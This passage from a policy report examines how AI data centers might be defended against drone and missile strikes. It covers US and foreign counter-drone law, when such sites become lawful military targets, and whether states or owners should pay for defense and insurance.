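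These results are encouraging, but they are far from a test against an attack. The simulated failures were random and temporary, so they were independent of one another, which strikes would not be. Operators would also have to keep a copy of the central program at a second site, or one hit could stop the sharing of updates.

It is also unclear how well the method works for the largest models. In Google's tests, it matched the quality of ordinary training for models with up to 9 billion weights, while the largest models have trillions. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) says that methods of this kind reduce communication but combine updates less well. Google uses an improved way of combining them and found that the gap to ordinary training narrows as models grow, so the loss in quality may be small, but no one has published a test at the scale of Abilene.

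Dispersal could in theory go much further, to thousands of small computers connected over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes this as technically feasible but unlikely to match the leading companies' computing power this decade.

### Why companies still build large campuses

Epoch AI gives several reasons why companies keep building gigawatt sites even though links between sites are cheap. A single campus needs one set of permits and one local workforce, and its engineers have fewer links to maintain. It can also run any training method, including future ones that may need more communication than distant sites can handle. Crusoe has designed a campus in Wyoming that could grow to 10 gigawatts. Meta has built a gigawatt-scale cluster called Prometheus, and *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits it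 with making Meta's latest models possible.

Electricity supply is the main reason to spread sites out. American grid operators take more than 55 months to process a connection request above 200 megawatts, so several smaller sites may be ready sooner than one big one. Limits on power and cooling are already leading companies to split clusters of more than 100,000 chips across data centers, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). Epoch AI expects companies to spread out once they need more than about 10 gigawatts, with sites ranging from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts.

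Some of this dispersal would happen without defenders paying for it, but each site would still be a valuable target. A site with 300 megawatts of computing equipment would cost about $11 billion. The companies are also linking their sites to use every chip rather than keep some in reserve. Microsoft says its network lets it move work between sites and use the chips in the combined system as fully as possible.

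An idle reserve would be far more expensive than the links. Six sites need 200 megawatts of extra capacity to survive the loss of one, and that capacity would include $5.2 billion of computing hardware. If the hardware stays useful for five years, it loses about $1 billion in value every year, even without an attack. A company has little reason to spend that much unless it expects an attack, and even then the same money could buy a great deal of concrete and air defense.

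## What does the law say about defending a private data center, and about attacking one?

An American owner can put up walls and nets with little more than a building permit. But federal law bars private companies from using guns, jammers or interceptor drones against a drone, even one about to hit their building. Only some federal agencies and, since 2026, specially trained local police may do so.

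In wartime, international law also restricts the attacker. It protects civilian data centers, but a site loses that protection if armed forces use it in a way that helps them fight. Outsiders can rarely tell whether armed forces are using a site this way.

### Why an American owner may not shoot

The US government considers drones aircraft, according to Facilities Dive. The federal ban on destroying aircraft therefore covers small drones, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Shooting a drone and ramming it with an interceptor are both illegal. Data center owners also can't legally deploy surface-to-air missiles, according to Network World's *War in Middle East raises concerns about physical data center security* (2026).

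Jamming violates Section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids anyone to interfere deliberately with authorized radio communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) adds that taking over a drone's controls may break the law against computer hacking, and that intercepting its signals may break the wiretapping law.

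There are good reasons for these bans. Stray bullets and disabled drones can fall on people or property. A jammer can disrupt nearby phones or the navigation of passing aircraft. Guards can also mistake other things for drones. When people in New Jersey reported thousands of mysterious drones in late 2024, the FBI and other agencies concluded that some of them were ordinary airplanes, helicopters or stars.

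### Who may act instead

Since 2018, a federal law, 6 U.S.C. § 124n, has let the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security stop drones that threaten certain sites. The defense and energy departments have similar powers, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). In December 2025, the SAFER SKIES Act extended § 124n to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. Their authority ends on December 31, 2031, according to a Federal Communications Commission order (FCC, 2026).

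The two departments set the conditions in an interim final rule on July 1, 2026. Officers can take an online course to qualify to detect and track drones, but they need two weeks of training at an FBI center in Huntsville, Alabama, to qualify to disable or destroy drones. The rule excludes contractors, so a data center's own guards can't qualify. Police may use only technologies on a federal list.

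A senior agency official must sign a plan for each operation, though critical infrastructure sites can get a standing plan for up to a year. Before acting, officers must judge that the threat is credible and choose a proportionate response. They must alert the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within five minutes of activating the equipment, and must report any action against a drone within 48 hours.

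By July 1, the center had trained 61 officers from 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies. Together, they could have staffed only about a dozen posts around the clock. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, call the single training site an unnecessary bottleneck. The center gave priority to cities that hosted World Cup matches, which did not include Abilene, Memphis or New Carlisle.

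Police who wait for a call would usually arrive too late. A small drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers five kilometers in three minutes, so a trained team would have to be at the campus already, with its equipment running. The rule is also designed for criminals, smugglers and careless hobbyists. The armed forces would handle a raid by another country's military.

Even the police's right to jam drones is uncertain. On July 2, the FCC gave them permission for 180 days, so it expires at the end of December unless the FCC renews the order. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, has asked the FCC to reconsider (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions*, 2026). It wants safeguards for phone networks and argues that the FCC can't exempt local police from Section 333 when Congress chose not to.

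### What an owner may do alone

| Measure | Site owner | Trained local police |
|---|---|---|
| Nets, walls, fences, shelters | Yes | – |
| Cameras, microphones, infrared sensors, radar | Yes, though radar needs a radio license | Yes |
| Locating drones by their radio signals | Unclear | With detection training |
| Jamming or taking control | No | With the two-week course and approved equipment |
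| Shooting down or ramming | No | With the two-week course and approved equipment |

The law is least clear about radio detection. The rule lists cameras, infrared, acoustic sensors and radar as equipment that needs no special authority, but it doesn't mention receivers that pick up a drone's signals. Crenshaw and Roberti fear that owners will stop using these receivers, even just to learn a drone's position and speed.

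Another federal proposal would practically require such equipment. In May the FAA proposed letting owners of critical sites apply for flight restrictions overhead. Applicants would have to describe drone flights near the site over the previous 24 months. They would also need to be able to receive Remote ID, the identification signal that most drones must broadcast. Attackers are the least likely to broadcast it, so an owner who could detect only that signal would miss the most dangerous flights. A restriction would make it easier to prosecute intruders but would not let the owner stop them.

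The main argument for loosening the rules is a shortage of defenders. The interim rule acknowledges that there are too few federal teams for the threat, and local police will take years to fill the gap. But even Crenshaw and Roberti ask only for more training sites and clearer rules on detection, not for a private right to shoot.

Clearer detection rules would help without endangering anyone in the air. Arming private guards is harder to justify while nobody has attacked an American data center from the air, because accidents could easily do more harm than the drones. It would still make sense for Congress to decide in advance who may fire in a crisis, since crews need weeks of training.

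### Russia and Britain

Russia has moved toward letting companies defend themselves. Until recently, private firms could neither buy nor use counter-drone technology, Alexei Lukatsky of the Russian cybersecurity company Positive Technologies told the state broadcaster Vesti in October. He expects data centers to add jammers and anti-drone guns to the screens they use now, but says private companies lack people who know how to operate them. He thinks stopping missiles will remain a job for air defense. He did not say which legal act changed the rules, so it is unclear which companies and weapons it covers. An August decree also puts pressure on owners by letting the government temporarily take over poorly protected sites, Antoniuk reported.

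Britain's rules are closer to America's. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes deliberate radio interference a crime, and a 2021 law on unmanned aircraft gave new powers to the police rather than to site owners. Ukraine lets companies fire at drones, but only under military command.

### When a data center becomes a lawful target

The main rule is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Armed forces may attack only "military objectives", and an object has to meet two conditions to be one:

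- It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Everything else is a civilian object. Russia and Ukraine have both joined the treaty, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* notes. Iran, Israel and the United States have not, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

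According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data center can be a military objective only if that particular site is serving the military or is about to, so a contract between its owner and an army isn't enough. Storing intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI would count, but keeping personnel records for park rangers would not. Attacking the site must also offer a concrete military advantage, which is possible even if the army has copies of its data elsewhere.

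According to the analysis, an AI data center can become a lawful target if it is updating a model for military use or answering an army's requests, but not just because it once trained a model that an army now uses. Many AI companies serve all their customers from shared sites, so a campus built for civilian customers could become a lawful target without looking any different from outside.

The United States defines lawful military targets more broadly than most countries do. It holds that an object can be a target if it sustains the enemy's ability to wage war, for example by earning money that funds the war. A rival that adopted this view could argue that America's largest AI campuses are lawful targets because of their economic value, even if the military never used them.

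### Civilian customers in the same building

Once an army uses part of a data center, the whole building usually becomes a military objective. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) points out that cloud companies often keep military and civilian data on the same physical machines, separated only by software. An attacker could then claim that the machines contribute to military action.

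Lawyers disagree about how much protection the civilian part keeps. The United States and Israel treat a building as entirely military if an attacker can't hit its military part separately, so the attacker doesn't have to count the loss of civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks the attacker does have to count it. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* argues that the building, the servers and the data each need a separate assessment. At Abilene, the choice between these views could decide whether an attacker has to count the loss of billions of dollars' worth of civilian chips in one hall.

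SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, says data centers should not be considered lawful targets. But it also urges governments and operators to take precautions to keep data centers from becoming lawful targets, which implies that they can lose their protection.

Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule forbids attacking it if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An inconvenience like losing access to a bank account doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. A hospital outage counts if it endangers patients. Lawyers dispute whether lost data counts as damage.

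The attacker also has to consider only the effects it could foresee. Few outsiders know which services a data center hosts, but an attacker can at least predict wide disruption. An accidental fire at an OVHcloud site in Strasbourg in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

Under these rules, much of the disruption in the Gulf might count for little. The proportionality rule would protect an AI training site even less, because stopping a training run physically harms few people. The site's strongest protection might be the people on it. An attack on Abilene during a working day at the height of construction would have endangered thousands of civilians.

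Attackers also have to take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. In the ICRC's view, attackers have to use a cyber operation or a strike on one part of the building instead of destroying the whole site if it would bring the same advantage.

Defenders also have a duty to keep military computing away from civilian services where they can. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) warn in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about location and protection may determine the risk to civilians. South Korea has a separate data center for its military, but Hickey and colleagues say that many companies can't physically separate the work for now. They suggest labeling military workloads and publicizing the harm an attack would do to civilians, because an attacker has to take that harm into account.

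### Iran's reasons for striking Amazon

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard attacked Amazon's data centers to find out what role they played in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. That aim can't justify the strikes, because an attacker has to establish a site's military role beforehand. If the role is in doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker has to treat the site as civilian.

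Hickey and colleagues report that Iran also argued that the US military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. If true, this could have made the sites lawful targets. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Amazon's cloud hosts the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military. But nobody has shown publicly that Maven or any other military system ran in the buildings Iran hit.

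American rules make it less likely that the sites held military data, because cloud contractors have to keep such data inside the United States or on military premises unless an official authorizes an exception. Just Security considers it more plausible that armed forces used the sites to run AI, because a nearby data center responds faster.

Published opinions differ more in emphasis than on the law. Scholars cited by The Intercept (2026) think that military use can make a commercial cloud site a lawful target, and *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), agrees that it may. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) calls the legal question serious but finds no public proof that the sites Iran struck qualified. Unless Iran had secret intelligence that they did, the strikes were unlawful.

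The same test applies to Iran's enemies, who reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. The site linked to Bank Sepah, hit six days later, is a harder case because soldiers' pay records are more closely tied to military action than park rangers' files, but much less closely than targeting data.

### Ukraine's reasons for striking Yandex

Kyiv described the attacks on Yandex as retaliation for Russian strikes on similar sites (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*). *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that President Zelensky did not claim responsibility for them but said that Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion". Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports that Russia had damaged or destroyed the data centers of at least eight companies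 in Ukraine since late September.

Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Russia's strikes do not make Yandex a lawful target. Russia's talk of a "digital detox" does not justify its own attacks either, because it describes an effect on the public rather than a military advantage.

*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines both countries' justifications. The pro-Kremlin outlet ANNA News cited the two professors in November under a headline saying that Ukraine was violating international law. The article itself says only that the strikes may conflict with the law, because Ukraine has not shown that the sites had a military use.

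The best published argument for Ukraine comes from an earlier case. In July, Ukraine hit warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries, and Zelensky said that they supplied parts for drones. An analysis in Just Security found that the warehouses were lawful targets if that was true. The same reasoning would cover Yandex if the Russian army used its servers. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training language models, but that alone doesn't connect them to the war. Russian Railways, which also moves military supplies, had outages after the Sasovo strike. Ukraine could cite the outages, but it would have to show that the site ran freight operations and not just ticket sales.

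Evidence about one of a company's sites would not automatically justify attacking the others. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* argues that common ownership doesn't make a company's warehouses a single target, though lawyers may sometimes assess parts of one working system together. Iran's list of 29 technology sites is open to the same objection if Iran chose them only because of who owned them. A cloud company's sites are harder to assess separately than warehouses, because pieces of one military file may be stored at several sites.

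### Does air defense make a site a target?

Walls, nets and shelters do not change a data center's legal status. A military gun or missile launcher is a military objective, so an enemy may attack it wherever it stands. A civilian data center nearby remains civilian, but the enemy may damage it while attacking the gun, as long as the damage isn't excessive. Putting the gun on the roof is riskier, because the building then serves as a firing position and probably becomes a military objective too.

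As an exception, the treaty forbids attacks, under certain conditions, on weapons that only defend dams, dikes or nuclear power stations. It makes no such exception for data centers. To preserve a data center's civilian status, its defenders should put their weapons on separate ground, far enough away that an attack on the weapons would not damage the halls.

Company employees who fire the weapons may also lose their protection from attack while they do so, because the law may treat them as taking a direct part in hostilities. Using military crews instead would avoid this problem.

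These legal risks matter less than they seem to. An enemy that obeys the law would not attack a purely civilian data center, and Emily Harding of CSIS doubts that Iran or Russia would care about such distinctions. Against an enemy that ignores the law, a well-placed gun is probably more useful to an owner than the legal protection it puts at risk.

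## Should governments or owners provide and pay for the defense?

Owners can reasonably pay for walls, spare transformers and distant copies of their data, but only a government can run national radar networks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles. Point defense against drones is harder to assign. The owner of a large campus could afford it, but in peacetime most of the benefit may go to customers and the wider public, leaving the owner little reason to buy it.

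Russia and Ukraine have both left companies to pay for point defense. Ukrainian companies' crews belong to the national air defense system, while Russian companies have had to rely mostly on nets, cables and guards.

### The case for the state

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. Area defense comes close. A fighter that shoots down a cruise missile on its way to Abilene protects the campus, the town and everything else the missile might have hit, whether or not anyone there paid. If the fighter depended on voluntary payments, each owner could wait for the others to pay, and the region would end up with too little defense. Taxes solve this problem by making payment compulsory. *In Russia, Private Companies Have Been Left to Pick Up the Tab* (Prokopenko, 2026) describes a basic bargain in which people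 and companies pay taxes and the state keeps them and their property safe.

Companies also lack the means to defend themselves. Emily Harding writes in an article for CSIS that technology firms have guards and analysts but no air defenses, and nothing like America's $80 billion intelligence community. She wants the government to share more intelligence with them, because firms complain that what they get now is thin, inconsistent or late. Oleksandr Fediienko, who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee in Ukraine's parliament, considers defense against air attack entirely the state's job, since companies physically can't do it. But he said the state can't put air defense at every data center, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. If he is right about both, many data centers will have no point defense.

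Much of the loss from an attack falls on people who had no say in how well the owner protected the site. Shoppers, taxi drivers and bank customers across Russia lost services when drones hit Yandex. The Foreign Policy Research Institute article recommends that the US government designate the most important clusters of data centers as "National Compute Nodes". These clusters would get priority for transformers, fiber routes and electricity, along with physical defenses comparable to those of strategic ports and air bases.

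These arguments don't all support the same policy. The shared benefit of area defense is a good reason for taxpayers to fund it and for the state to run it. But a gun beside a data center mostly protects that data center, so it is much less of a public good. The losses an attack would cause to outsiders are a reason for the government to require owners to buy more protection, or to subsidize it, neither of which requires sending soldiers.

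### The case for the owners

The owner decides where to build, how many chips to put in one hall and whether the transformers stand in the open. If the army defends every site for free, it creates moral hazard, because an owner can save money on spacing and walls, or build within range of a hostile state, and leave taxpayers with part of the risk.

A free American defense of data centers in the Gulf would hide a real cost of building there. The UAE revised its plans for the Stargate campus after Iran's attacks, which suggests that developers and host governments respond to danger when they expect to bear the loss. Connor Martin argues in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that no cloud company can reasonably promise its Gulf customers that the strikes won't happen again.

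Moral hazard is a weaker objection inside the United States. Companies choose Texas or Indiana mainly for electricity, land and permits, and the risk of a missile attack is probably too small to change that choice. Free protection might affect the size of sites more than their location. If the government promised to defend only the most important clusters, companies would have another reason to concentrate their chips in those clusters.

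Owners also profit from the sites, and protection is cheap compared with what they already spend on building them. Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, found that many data centers spend 5 percent or less of their construction budget on physical protection, and that large companies sometimes spend less than 1 percent. The association represents firms that sell security equipment, so it has an interest in making current spending look inadequate. But 1 percent of the cost of Abilene's buildings and utility works would be about $100 million, several times the first-year cost of defending the campus against slow drones.

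Profit alone is a poor reason to withhold public defense from data centers. Ports and oil terminals are profitable too, and their owners pay taxes partly in return for protection. An enemy state would probably attack an American data center because of a conflict with the United States that the owner did not cause.

### What a defense is worth, and to whom

Suppose a campus is worth $30 billion, about what Abilene cost. Each year there is a 0.1 percent chance of an attack that destroys a fifth of it. The owner's expected loss is

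0.001 × 0.2 × $30 billion = $6 million a year

A defense that halves this loss is worth $3 million a year to the owner. If customers and the wider public together lose nine times as much as the owner, the total loss is ten times as large, and the same defense is worth $30 million a year to society.

| | Owner alone | Owner and everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in one attack | $6 billion | $60 billion |
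| Expected loss per year | $6 million | $60 million |
| Value of halving it | $3 million a year | $30 million a year |

The defense against slow drones priced earlier would cost about $12 million to $14 million a year if the equipment lasts five years. At these odds, a careful owner would not buy it, even though society would want it. Missile defense looks much worse, because all three layers would cost nearly $800 million, or $40 million a year over 20 years, before paying for missile crews and maintenance. Even if they stopped every attack, they would save society only $60 million a year.

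Only the value of the campus rests on evidence. The other inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on some of them:

- **The chance of attack.** No one has attacked an American data center from the air, so there is no record from which to calculate it. The drone defense would pay for itself to the owner if the chance were above about 0.4 percent a year, or one in 230. For society, one in 2,300 would be enough.
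- **The share destroyed.** One drone might ruin far less than a fifth of a campus, while a large raid could ruin more.
- **The effect of the defense.** It might stop nearly all of a small drone raid and have no effect on missiles.
- **The losses of others.** At a 0.1 percent chance, the drone defense is worth its cost to society if others lose at least 3.3 times as much as the owner. That is plausible for a cloud site that serves banks and hospitals, but less so for a site that only trains models.

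Further study may show more clearly how data center failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had planned to study this but stopped during the 2026 government shutdown, according to Bloomberg Government.

An average yearly probability also hides how much the risk rises during a war. A figure of 0.1 percent could mean a 1 percent chance of war each year and a 10 percent chance that the enemy hits this campus during the war. Once the war began, halving the loss would be worth about $300 million to the owner, who would then be willing to pay for guns. But every other owner would want them at the same time, and crews need training. A government can prepare more cheaply by keeping mobile equipment and trained crews in reserve and sending them where the danger is greatest.

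A data center may also have no single owner. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Each would bear part of the loss from an attack, and each might expect the others to pay for protection unless their contracts specify who pays.

### The nuclear plant precedent

American regulators settled a similar question for nuclear power in 1967. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13), a company that applies to build or run a nuclear plant doesn't have to protect it against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule grew out of a dispute over the Turkey Point reactors in Florida, where an opponent wanted a design that could withstand an attack from Cuba. The regulator replied that such defense was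 the government's job, and a federal appeals court upheld this view in 1968. A later NRC rule, *Attacks and destructive acts*, extends the exemption to newer types of license and design approval.

Owners of nuclear plants still have security duties. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) explains that the NRC bases its requirements inside each plant's boundary on the plant's weak points and what an attack could cause. In practice, owners pay for armed guards and barriers that could stop a small group of attackers on the ground, while the armed forces are responsible for defending against missiles and bombers.

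The exemption's weakness is that it frees the owner from a duty without giving that duty to anyone in particular. It does not oblige the military to put an air defense battery beside any reactor. Reactors at least have thick concrete around them for safety reasons, which would give them some protection. Data centers have light metal roofs, so the same exemption would leave them much more exposed.

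The United States has no comparable licensing system for data centers. Bloomberg Government reported that owners set their own standards for physical security and that, as of April, the Trump administration had not indicated that it wanted new standards. Some former officials and people in the industry told the publication that security should move closer to the level at nuclear plants. That would mean more guards and barriers but no air defense. In June the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) called for a federal framework to update data center security and warned that the sites are increasingly valuable targets for physical attack.

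If Congress writes such a framework, it could exempt owners from having to stop missiles but still require fire compartments and spare transformers in new projects. Both also help after an accident, so the case for requiring them doesn't depend on how likely war is.

### Russia makes owners responsible

On August 24, 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 604, which lets the state take control of a critical site if the owner repairs it too slowly or fails to protect it, including by taking ineffective measures against drones. According to Meduza's *Here’s what we know about Putin’s decree empowering the Russian state* (2026), the decree covers energy, industry, communications, transport and other sites important to the country. A temporary administrator runs the site for as long as the authorities decide and pays for upkeep from the site's revenue, but may not sell it. The wording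 appears broad enough to cover the Yandex data centers that burned in October.

The decree sets no standards or deadlines, so owners can't tell in advance how much protection is enough. It also doesn't specify who pays. The law firm Morgan Lewis thinks the decree could require businesses to arrange and fund their own drone defense (Morgan Lewis' *Russia’s President Adopts New Decree on Forced Takeover of Businesses* (2026)). A fuel industry source told Kommersant that refinery owners worry because the decree doesn't divide responsibility between them and the Defense Ministry. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov blamed the owners, saying they often give security too little attention.

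Yet the owners had few ways to stop a drone. Meduza reported in August that only certain state agencies, departmental security services and private security firms could jam or destroy one. A business had to hire licensed guards and then get permission to switch on a jammer, a process that involved the Defense Ministry, the radio frequency commission and the communications regulator. The state later eased its limits on private counter-drone equipment.

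The threat of losing a business may not produce good defenses, even though it is a strong incentive. The Russian lawyer Sergei Uchitel warned that "temporary" state control eventually forces the owner to sell on bad terms, according to Euronews' *Putin signs decree allowing state seizure of businesses hit by drone strikes* (2026). The Russian businesses of Danone and the brewer Baltika both changed owners after earlier takeovers. Morgan Lewis says that in about two thirds of such cases the administrator was not the state property agency, but often a Russian group in the same line of business. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the Kremlin's motive was probably in part to raise revenue, according to its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 24, 2026* (2026). A deputy prime minister promised that the state would use the decree only in selected cases. Owners who doubt that promise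 may invest less in sites the state could seize.

Russian companies were already spending heavily on drone defense before the decree. Prokopenko cites an estimate of about 100 billion rubles (about $1.3 billion at the early 2026 exchange rate) in 2024 and probably twice as much in 2025. In August 2025 the main business lobby asked the state to refund half the cost and allow tax deductions. The Finance Ministry refused, calling the spending one-off and individual.

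The money often bought simple equipment, because companies can't use military air defense systems. At the Taneco refinery, metal cables over a distillation column stopped a drone in April 2024. The state has contributed some people. In December 2025 Putin authorized calling up reservists to guard critical sites, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin authorizes call-up of military reservists to guard critical infrastructure* (2025).

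Refining fell by about half in November 2026 despite these defenses. But this is weak evidence of how private air defense would work if companies had good weapons, because Russian firms were responsible for defense but lacked such weapons.

Since Russian data center operators expect to pass on such costs, the public pays for part of the defense through prices instead of taxes.

### Ukraine's companies pay and the air force commands

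Ukraine's government created a private air defense program by resolution in November 2025. Owners can train their own staff or hire a licensed security firm. Most crew members are combat veterans, and the military controls when they fire, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine lets companies build their own air defense*. The program is meant to spare the air force from covering every site itself.

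The companies bear most of the cost. They pay to set up and run their teams, though they can obtain some air defense equipment from military units, according to Ukrinform's *Приватна ППО знищила вже майже 90 повітряних цілей* (2026). About half of the applicants authorized by the time of an Odessa Journal report ran critical infrastructure, and the rest were other private businesses.

Turning permits into working crews took time, even in a country under attack every night. By August, nine months after the program began, 51 companies had joined but only four had crews on combat duty, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s private air defense has quadrupled since spring*. Those crews had shot down more than 50 Shaheds. By November 16, the total for all teams was almost 90 aerial targets.

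On November 4 the government changed the rules so that an enrolled company may defend another company's site under contract. Companies can also lend each other air defense equipment if the air force command agrees, Ukrinform reported. Several factories and a data center in one industrial district could therefore share a crew and split the cost, instead of each having its own. A neighbor could still refuse to pay and benefit anyway.

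The program suits owners who expect frequent attacks, such as a Ukrainian plant that drones threaten every week. In the example above, an American owner would pay $12 million to $14 million a year for a defense worth $3 million, so few would buy one just because they could get a license.

### Data centers on American army bases

In November 2026 the US Army offered private companies land on nine bases for power plants and data centers. The bases include Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state. Leases would last 25 years with a possible extension, and bids close on January 18, 2027, according to Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*.

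A military base already has a guarded perimeter, and many bases are far from homes, as CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission* notes. The military also has legal powers that private owners lack to stop drones. But published accounts of the Army's land offer mention no air defense for tenants. The Army seems more interested in what the companies can do for the bases. According to the solicitation quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026), the Army won't consider a data center without a power plant. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that developers must also be able to power the base for 14 days if the public grid fails.

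Earlier deals were similar. The Army picked the investment firm Carlyle to lease about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne to lease about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies will finance, build and run the sites at no upfront cost to taxpayers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. In return for each lease, the Army gets a share of the computing power for weapons systems and decision-making, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

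Under this arrangement, owners now pay for land with computing power, and they could eventually pay for public defense the same way. But a data center that runs weapons software for the Army would probably be a lawful target in wartime. The Army also did not choose the nine bases for their distance from foreign missiles. Lewis-McChord, for example, is near the Pacific coast, much closer than Abilene to where Chinese submarines might operate.

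### Who pays after an attack

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war. An insurer can cover a fire at one data center because the others it insures will probably not burn in the same year, but a war can destroy many insured buildings in a week. For this reason, London's insurers agreed in 1937 to stop covering war damage to property on land. Specialist policies now cover some of it, but a $30 billion campus would be a very large risk for that small market.

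Standard cloud contracts usually excuse a provider for failures caused by war or other events outside its control, so customers often can't claim compensation from the owner. Customers without backups, like those who lost data at Yandex, then bear the loss, and the owner has less reason to spend money on preventing it.

**Gulf premiums.** Most published prices for war insurance since March 2026 are for ships. The price of insuring a trip through the Strait of Hormuz rose from 0.08 percent to 1 percent of a ship's value within days, even though the US government had offered a guarantee (The News' *Gulf insurance costs soar 12-fold despite Trump guarantee* (2026)). Associations that insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going fleet gave 72 hours' notice that they would cancel some war cover. By mid-March the rate was about 5 percent, or $5 million for a $100 million tanker (Bloomberg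 Law's *Shipping Insurance Costs to Cross Hormuz Soar After Ship Attacks* (2026)). By about August, insurers had paid roughly $2 billion on more than 70 claims (Urosevic's *Barrel of oil now carries up to $8 in war risk insurance* (2026)).

These rates would be a poor guide to the price of insuring a data center. A ship is in danger only for a short trip and can avoid the area, while a data center is exposed all year. Martin says that the cost of insuring Gulf data centers is rising too, but gives no figures. Still, the shipping market shows that private insurance can become very expensive or unavailable when owners need it most.

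**Russia's insurers.** In 2025 Russia's Supreme Court made an insurer pay for damage from shelling and drones. It reasoned that the usual legal exclusion did not automatically apply because Russia had not declared war. Prokopenko says insurers responded by removing drone damage from standard policies and selling separate, more expensive cover. Publicly disclosed payouts to large businesses for drone damage came to only about 1 billion rubles in 2025. A broker estimated direct damage to the oil and gas sector alone at about a hundred times that.

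In July 2026 VSK, one of Russia's largest insurers, sought space for 50 racks of its own equipment in a commercial data center. CNews reported that the key requirement in its tender was resistance to drone attacks. VSK wanted structures that catch drones, bends in the ventilation ducts to weaken a blast, and protection against an explosion equal to 80 kilograms of TNT, close to the heavier Shahed warhead. Customers who make such demands can push owners to invest without a government order. But this works only if customers know how well a site is protected and can go elsewhere. Someone whose bank uses Yandex can't find out how well its data centers are protected or choose a different site.

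**A government insurer.** Harding proposes that the US government study whether insurance leaves losses from acts of war uncovered, and consider acting as a backup insurer so that companies can keep operating. Prokopenko cites two models, America's Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which splits losses between insurers and the Treasury, and Britain's Pool Re. Both were designed for terrorism, not for a missile campaign by another state. A closer precedent is the War Damage Corporation, through which the US government sold property owners insurance against enemy attack during the Second World War.

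The premium would influence where owners build and how well they protect their sites. In the example above, a fair premium for the campus would be $6 million a year, or 0.02 percent of its value. The owner of a site within reach of Iran's drones should pay many times that. If the government charged both owners the same, it would be subsidizing the more dangerous location. It could also give discounts for fire compartments, transformer shelters and distant backups, as ordinary insurers do for sprinklers. Insurance would not make replacement chips arrive any faster, so customers and the country would lose computing power even if the owner were fully reimbursed.

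### Four ways to divide the job

| Arrangement | Cost | Owner's incentives | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state provision | Taxpayers pay, about $16 billion for all layers at 20 campuses | Weak reason to choose a safer site or build walls | Years for missile defense | Voters can punish failure, but the military decides which sites to cover |
| Mandated private hardening | Owners pay and pass on part of it; 5–10% of construction by one Russian estimate | Good if the rules are clear, though owners may do only the minimum | Fast for nets, slow for roofs and finished halls | Clear, if inspectors check the work |
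| Fees for public defense | Owners pay according to value and risk | Good if dangerous sites pay more | As slow as state provision at first | The state answers for results, and owners can ask what they paid for |
| Licensed private defense | Owners pay for crews and most weapons | Strong where attacks are common, weak elsewhere | Months in Ukraine | Unclear unless the military commands the crews |

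Governments would find it hard to justify fully providing and paying for point defense, because this would tie up scarce Patriot batteries at sites whose owners paid nothing extra for them. Full government provision makes more sense for area defense, which the country needs for its cities and bases anyway.

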